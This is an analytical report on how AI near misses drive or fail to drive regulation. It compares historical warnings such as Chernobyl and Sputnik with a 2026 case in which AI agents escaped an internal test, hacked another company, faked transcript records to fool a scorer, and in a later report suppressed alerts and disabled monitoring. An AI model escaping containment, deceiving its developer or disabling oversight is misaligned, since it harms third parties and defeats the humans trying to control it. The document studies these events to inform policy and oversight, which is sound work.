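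The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

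For AI, the delay is the most worrying part. A six-year response may be adequate for a danger that changes slowly, but AI developers will have replaced their models many times in six years. The response also depended on an election and on a president who found the issue politically useful. A warning can therefore eventually lead to a strong policy whose timing and scope nobody could have counted on.

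### Hoping for a Chernobyl, getting a Sputnik

Some people expect AI to cause a disaster too large to ignore. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, thinks a Chernobyl-style event is only a matter of time. Others think such an event is the most likely route to strict regulation, and a few almost seem to look forward to it.

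The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 led to reforms. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, governments agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, and the world's plant operators set up an international association similar to INPO. But near misses had already revealed the danger. In 1983, tests at a similar reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers did not correct the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it when they pressed the emergency button. People who hope for a "Chernobyl moment" in AI are in effect conceding that smaller warnings will fail.

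Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks even a disaster might not help. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care because it has decided this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore argues that a warning works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

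Her example is a little too convenient, because investigators would look closely at a machine that all the dead patients had in common. Chernobyl's explosion was impossible to hide for long. Her broader point fits the historical record better, since the reporting system of 1976, the funding pause of 2014 and the test ban of 1963 all grew out of proposals people had promoted for years.

A frightening event can also make people go faster. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and Americans already knew broadly that Soviet rockets were improving, but the satellite made that progress feel real. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science and language education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was triple its level before the launch. Many Americans also came to believe that the Soviet Union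 was far ahead in missiles, although the United States had more.

Sputnik was a warning about a rival, so the natural response was to catch up. An AI incident can also be a warning about the technology itself, because an agent that breaks into a company is dangerous as well as very capable. If an American lab causes the next incident, people may ask why it was so careless, but if a Chinese model does something equally alarming, many in Washington will probably ask how soon American models can do the same.

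### Cases chosen for how they ended

These cases are all famous because of what happened later, so they are a poor guide to how often warnings work. If better instructions had reached Three Mile Island in 1978, the operators there would have left the emergency cooling on, the accident would have been a minor incident, and hardly anyone would remember the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

Looking back from disasters for earlier warnings can greatly overstate how often an industry ignores near misses. Suppose an industry has 1,000 near misses and heeds half of them. Disasters follow 5% of the 500 it ignores and 1% of the 500 it heeds, or 25 and 5 disasters. A historian who starts from those 30 disasters will find that the industry ignored the earlier near miss in 25 cases, or 83%, although it ignored only half of all its near misses.

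Optimists also choose their cases by outcome. They cite the hotline and the aviation reporting system because those survived, and seldom mention the committees and promises that followed other scares and achieved nothing. The cases are still useful for working out what helps make a warning effective, as long as nobody counts them to estimate how often warnings are effective.

### How AI compares

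Five features seem to have mattered most: visible harm, agreement about the cause, a readily available remedy, weak rivalry and a body able to enforce the change. None was strictly necessary. The 2014 mishaps made nobody ill, and no higher authority could enforce a treaty between the superpowers.

How visible a harm is depends more on what people notice in their own lives than on its technical seriousness. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two attacks by human hackers. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and drivers queued for petrol. The July breach was more like the attack in Ukraine, since it alarmed experts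 but disrupted almost nobody's daily life.

People also have trouble agreeing on what causes AI incidents. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit detailed investigations with keeping fatal airline crashes below one per twenty million flight hours. Investigators of an AI incident can read the agents' messages, as they did in July, but they cannot yet trace an agent's decision to a faulty part and replace that part. Labs can already isolate and monitor their agents better, but they have no reliable way to remove a model's tendency to cheat.

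| Case | Visible harm | Agreed cause | Available remedy | Rivalry | Body able to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA Flight 514, 1974 | 92 deaths | Partly; investigators split over the main cause | Clearer procedures, shared reports | Weak on safety | FAA |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ruined reactor, little harm to people | Largely | Better training, shared lessons | Weak, mostly local monopolies | NRC, helped by INPO and insurers |
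| Laboratory mishaps, 2014 | None | Yes, but unrelated to the research that lost funding | Funding pause | Moderate, between scientists | Funding agencies, for public money only |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very little | Partly | Hotline, test ban already under discussion | Extreme | None, but each side could detect most banned tests |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Tens of millions of deaths | No | Several, mostly neglected | Moderate, between countries | National governments only |
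| Chernobyl, 1986 | Deaths, mass evacuation | Disputed for years | Changes to the reactors | Strong, between Cold War blocs | Soviet state |
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | Yes | More spending on science and rockets | Extreme | None needed |
| AI after the July 2026 breach | One company's servers and data | Disputed | Isolation and monitoring, but no reliable cure for cheating | Strong, between labs and between countries | No dedicated safety regulator |

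## How outsiders can make a lab act on a near miss

OpenAI has no dedicated safety regulator, so most of the changes it made after July were voluntary, and it could reverse them. Outsiders can make that harder by requiring labs to report incidents, investigating them, suing, or passing new laws. All four were under way within four months of the breach.

### What labs have to report

The public knows about the July breach because the agents attacked another company, which noticed. A commentary titled *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls this "highly fortunate", since OpenAI's internal failures might otherwise have stayed secret.

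California already had a reporting law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), four kinds of event qualify:

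- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

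Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

That is too simple, because the fourth kind of event requires no harm, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found parts that agents had successfully faked. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that a few small fakes do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave the state's view 16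 days before the investigators published this evidence.

A later discovery fits the law better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also told California, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

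European rules have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident", with few exceptions, as one that has already done harm. Labs can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code mentions near misses mainly as background that may help explain a serious incident. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the breach. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the breach under the code, though the company said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

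### Whether near misses should count

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, pesticides and dams. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A rule that covers only major harm would miss nearly all the incidents such a hospital could learn from.

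They identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table compares how these choices are made in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, SB 53 and a plan by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Ortega modelled the plan, set out in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

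| Choice | Aviation system | SB 53 | Ortega's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly oversight | Preventing threats to national security |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to the state | Developers to a federal agency |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, theft of weights | National security |
| How far the danger must have gone | No harm needed | Usually death, injury or catastrophe | No harm needed |
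| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory, within 24 hours |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | State keeps reports confidential | Agency knows the developer |
| What happens next | NASA shares warnings | State reviews reports and publishes a yearly summary | Agency investigates and can order changes |

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system's goal largely determines its other design choices. A system meant for learning protects people who admit mistakes, because it depends on their reports, while one meant to hold companies responsible needs penalties, which make people reluctant to admit anything. Few systems do both well, so an industry may need a separate system for each goal.

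Advocates of AI reporting often want to copy aviation's reporting system, which has received more than two million reports. NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it did little good. Wei and Heim doubt that AI labs, which compete fiercely, would be keener to join.

Ortega would make reporting compulsory. Before releasing a model, a lab would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. If a lab had claimed that its agents could not leave a closed environment, the first escape would be reportable. But the lab would write the claims, and vague claims are hard to weaken. The plan also covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered the unreleased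 prototype mainly responsible for the July breach.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria on ten incidents to see which would get international attention. The criteria assigned five incidents a coordinated response and two a lesser alert, and discarded the other three. One of those three was a near miss, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The test shows how easily a carefully written rule can miss the kind of event it was partly meant to catch, but it is weak evidence of how often such rules fail, because it covered only ten cases and the designers applied their own criteria.

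Gomez and colleagues also criticise existing AI laws for judging each incident separately. European banks, by contrast, have to combine computer failures that share a cause. A similar rule might have changed how OpenAI saw the weeks before the attack. Agents exchanged messages in May, took over a shared service in June and crashed it in July. Each problem looks modest on its own, but someone who had to file them together would have noticed that the same behaviour was getting worse.

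### Whether a duty to report leads to concealment

A lab that has to report every incident it discovers has a reason not to look very hard for them. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the lab with the worst monitoring may have the fewest incidents to report.

Companies have used loopholes elsewhere. Some American states excused firms from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, firms kept quiet even when the thieves had taken the encryption key too. After states closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The same research found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. So compulsory reporting can make people safer if the definition of a reportable incident is tight. But victims of identity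 theft expose silent companies by complaining to the authorities, whereas an AI agent that escapes and does no harm has no victims to complain.

OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. By early September it had asked California to make labs monitor models during training and testing, so that they couldn't avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. OpenAI had earlier opposed the law it was asking to strengthen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, labs would watch for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

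The proposed definition describes the attack on Hugging Face almost perfectly, but it would leave out the intrusion of 19 July, when agents took control of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a lab's internal controls, so it had not overlooked the problem. Still, the definition is a good example of a rule that fits a past failure better than it fits future ones.

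### Who gets to investigate

A short incident report rarely explains why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public data usually omits an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which are often what an investigator needs most. To see them, an outside investigator needs access to the lab's internal records.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, but it set the terms. It first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. It chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first sightings in May and the intrusion of 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied heavily on AI agents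 to read the transcripts, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that it wouldn't let them describe. They wrote that it had not. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

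Several readers contrasted these terms with those of an air-crash inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing an airline's invitation, and it decides what to ask and publish. It has no power to punish, which Wei and Heim think makes companies more willing to cooperate. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The airline and the plane's manufacturer usually supply experts, so an independent inquiry can still include the company.

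The critics have a good case, and the investigators' own account supports part of it. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stood by their conclusions. Crash investigators don't have this worry, because an airline can't refuse an inquiry into its next crash. Still, the findings about the attack and the forged records show that the report wasn't a whitewash.

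The investigation's worst gap was in its coverage of OpenAI itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more ambitious plan, which METR had published the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI. Outsiders would lead the inquiry into any very serious incident, or at least review it in depth. They would first establish what the agents did and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the lab's planned fixes would remove the cause.

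To do this they would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough method would be to remove part of the training data and see whether the misbehaviour goes away, which is about as close as anyone can now come to finding the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. It had counted 44 incidents across the major developers by May, so someone would have to choose which ones to investigate fully.

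Labs have since given outsiders somewhat more access. METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But OpenAI could decline the next exercise.

A subpoena is harder to decline. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and "lost control" could cover some trivial events. If the figures are roughly right, though, the state learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed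 publicly.

### Making a lab pay for the larger danger

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use small disasters to charge labs for the risk of large ones. Ordinary liability can't deter a catastrophe, which Weil calls an uninsurable risk. If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, no lab or insurer could pay, and there might be no court left to order payment.

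He would therefore collect the money earlier. When a system does limited harm in a way that reveals an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. In one of his examples, an AI system has trouble finding volunteers for a drug trial, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The trial injures patients, and the case also reveals that the system will deceive people to reach its goal.

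Suppose that each year a lab's system has a 10% chance of an accident costing $10 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. An accident happens once in ten years on average, so a court that wanted the lab to bear that cost would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each accident:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) / chance of a compensable accident

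Under ordinary liability the lab expects to pay $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that halves both risks. With the punitive damages it expects to pay $101 million a year, and the safeguard cuts that by about $50 million, which is more than it costs. Only the lab that fails pays these damages, so they would slow it down even in Tan's race, where the shared harm from a catastrophe does not.

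The scheme can also reward a lab for reducing only the smaller risk. Suppose the lab halves the chance of the accident but does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. If the court still adds $1 billion for each accident, the lab saves as much as it would with the better safeguard. To prevent this, the court would have to notice that accidents had become rarer but catastrophe had not become less likely, and double the damages. Weil recognises the problem and would set higher damages where preventing the small harm would also do most to prevent the large one, but a court would need very good technical evidence to apply that rule.

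Estimating the chance of catastrophe is harder still. In the 2023 forecasting study, the worried group's final estimate of the risk from AI was more than 160 times the sceptics'. If expert witnesses disagreed that much about one system, the damages they recommended would differ by the same factor.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop for these cases. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. A plaintiff could still argue for it by citing a 1993 case, in which the court upheld an award of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

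Weil's proposal would also rarely apply to a true near miss, because someone must be harmed before anyone can sue for damages. Even Hugging Face, which suffered a break-in, chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation.

### California's suit over the breach

A state can sue without waiting for an injured customer. Bonta did so on 16 November, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also argues that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

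The penalties could be tiny. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations in the suit. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once, the two would owe $400,000 in total, roughly what the outside investigators spent on computing. They would owe far more if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

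His request for a court order matters more, because a judge could require safeguards that OpenAI has so far adopted voluntarily and punish the company if it dropped them. This is the most direct attempt yet to make last summer's changes permanent. But a nuisance claim over experiments inside a company is unusual, and the case could take years.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) shows how publishing such material may have hurt the company. Bonta cites OpenAI's October announcement about agents that disabled monitoring and a company research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

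Lawyers at other labs have probably noticed. If a lab's frank research becomes evidence against it, the next lab may publish less, which is the strongest reason to worry about concealment. But Bonta's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, and a company could too easily avoid a suit if publishing a few candid reports were enough. Aviation largely avoids this conflict by having one body learn from incidents and another punish those responsible. In California, a law keeps incident reports confidential, but the attorney general can demand much the same information for a lawsuit.

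### When a shock changes the law

A focusing event, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term, is a sudden, uncommon event that draws wide attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997) he added that it must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm should affect a recognisable place or group, and the public and policymakers should learn of the event at about the same time, because this gives the people who benefit from existing policy little chance to prepare.

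Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An organised group of engineers and scientists used each earthquake to press for better preparation. Hurricanes had hardly any such group, and Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. The best example of a shock breaking a deadlock is the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade, and it passed one in August 1990.

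His later work is less encouraging. *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes how commissions recommended aviation security reforms after earlier disasters, but Congress adopted many of them only after the attacks of September 2001. He has also argued that official "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents, written to show that an organisation has responded, whether or not it learned anything.

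By Birkland's standards, the July breach had a good chance of changing the law, because it was sudden, it had a clear victim, and proposals already existed. In 2024 California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, eight members of Congress wrote that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the older bill would have covered the breach.

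Mission Local went back to the members of Congress in September. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal rules. The breach seems to have given the bill's supporters better arguments without winning over many of its opponents.

Officials were busy all the same:

| Response in 2026 | Legal force | Main concern |
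|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep evidence, August | Preparation for possible legal action | The break-in |
| Hearing in California, 10 August | None | The gap in SB 53 |
| Three state lawmakers call for a safety pact, early September | None | Loss of control |
| Senators question OpenAI, September | Requests for answers | Loss of control and OpenAI's response |
| Four California bills that OpenAI endorsed, September | Awaiting the governor's decision at the time | Outside assessment, auditors, children, biological threats |
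| White House Accord, 29 September | No penalties | Controls and auditing |
| California's suit, 16 November | Court could order changes | The break-in, loss of control, misleading statements |

In the two months after the July breach, there were investigations and proposals, but no new binding rules applied to labs. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported in September that a federal safety law looked unlikely before the November election. The four California bills described in Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* were further along. Two of them could help with incidents like July's by setting up a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. The other two had little to do with agents escaping from their developers.

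Many officials also saw the breach mainly as a hacking case. This made it easy to understand, and governments already have laws and police for hacking. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. Stronger defences against hackers would also not help anyone find out why an agent had started hacking. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identifies the harder problem for lawmakers as deciding what to do about serious incidents in training and testing that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe.

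Some proposed remedies matched the headlines better than what had actually happened. Khanna wanted a new institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he called "the exact issue that caused" the incident, and his proposal at least addresses a real cause. Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) proposes a means of shutting models down. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment in July, but for days it did not know that it needed to. A working alarm would have helped more in July, though a kill switch may be a sensible precaution against a more capable system.

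### The cost of exaggeration

People who want stricter rules are tempted to play up every incident, and they can lose credibility by doing so. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, when its agents had escaped from an internal test. A company's lawyers can use small errors like this to cast doubt on everything else.

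The count of 80 incidents in Bonta's suit carries a larger risk. If most turn out to be cases where an agent briefly opened a forbidden web page, the public may conclude that the state exaggerated the rest. An OpenAI employee told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", according to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases (2026). The remark could mean that the company had ignored a growing danger, or that most such incidents are too minor to matter. Nobody can tell which without knowing how serious each incident was.

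The nuclear industry grades events on an international scale from 1 to 7. The grade depends partly on how much of a plant's protection failed, so an event can rank fairly high even if it hurts nobody. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 was graded 3, while Three Mile Island was graded 5. Labs and regulators could grade an AI agent's escape in a similar way, by counting the safeguards the agent got past and those that still stood between it and serious harm.
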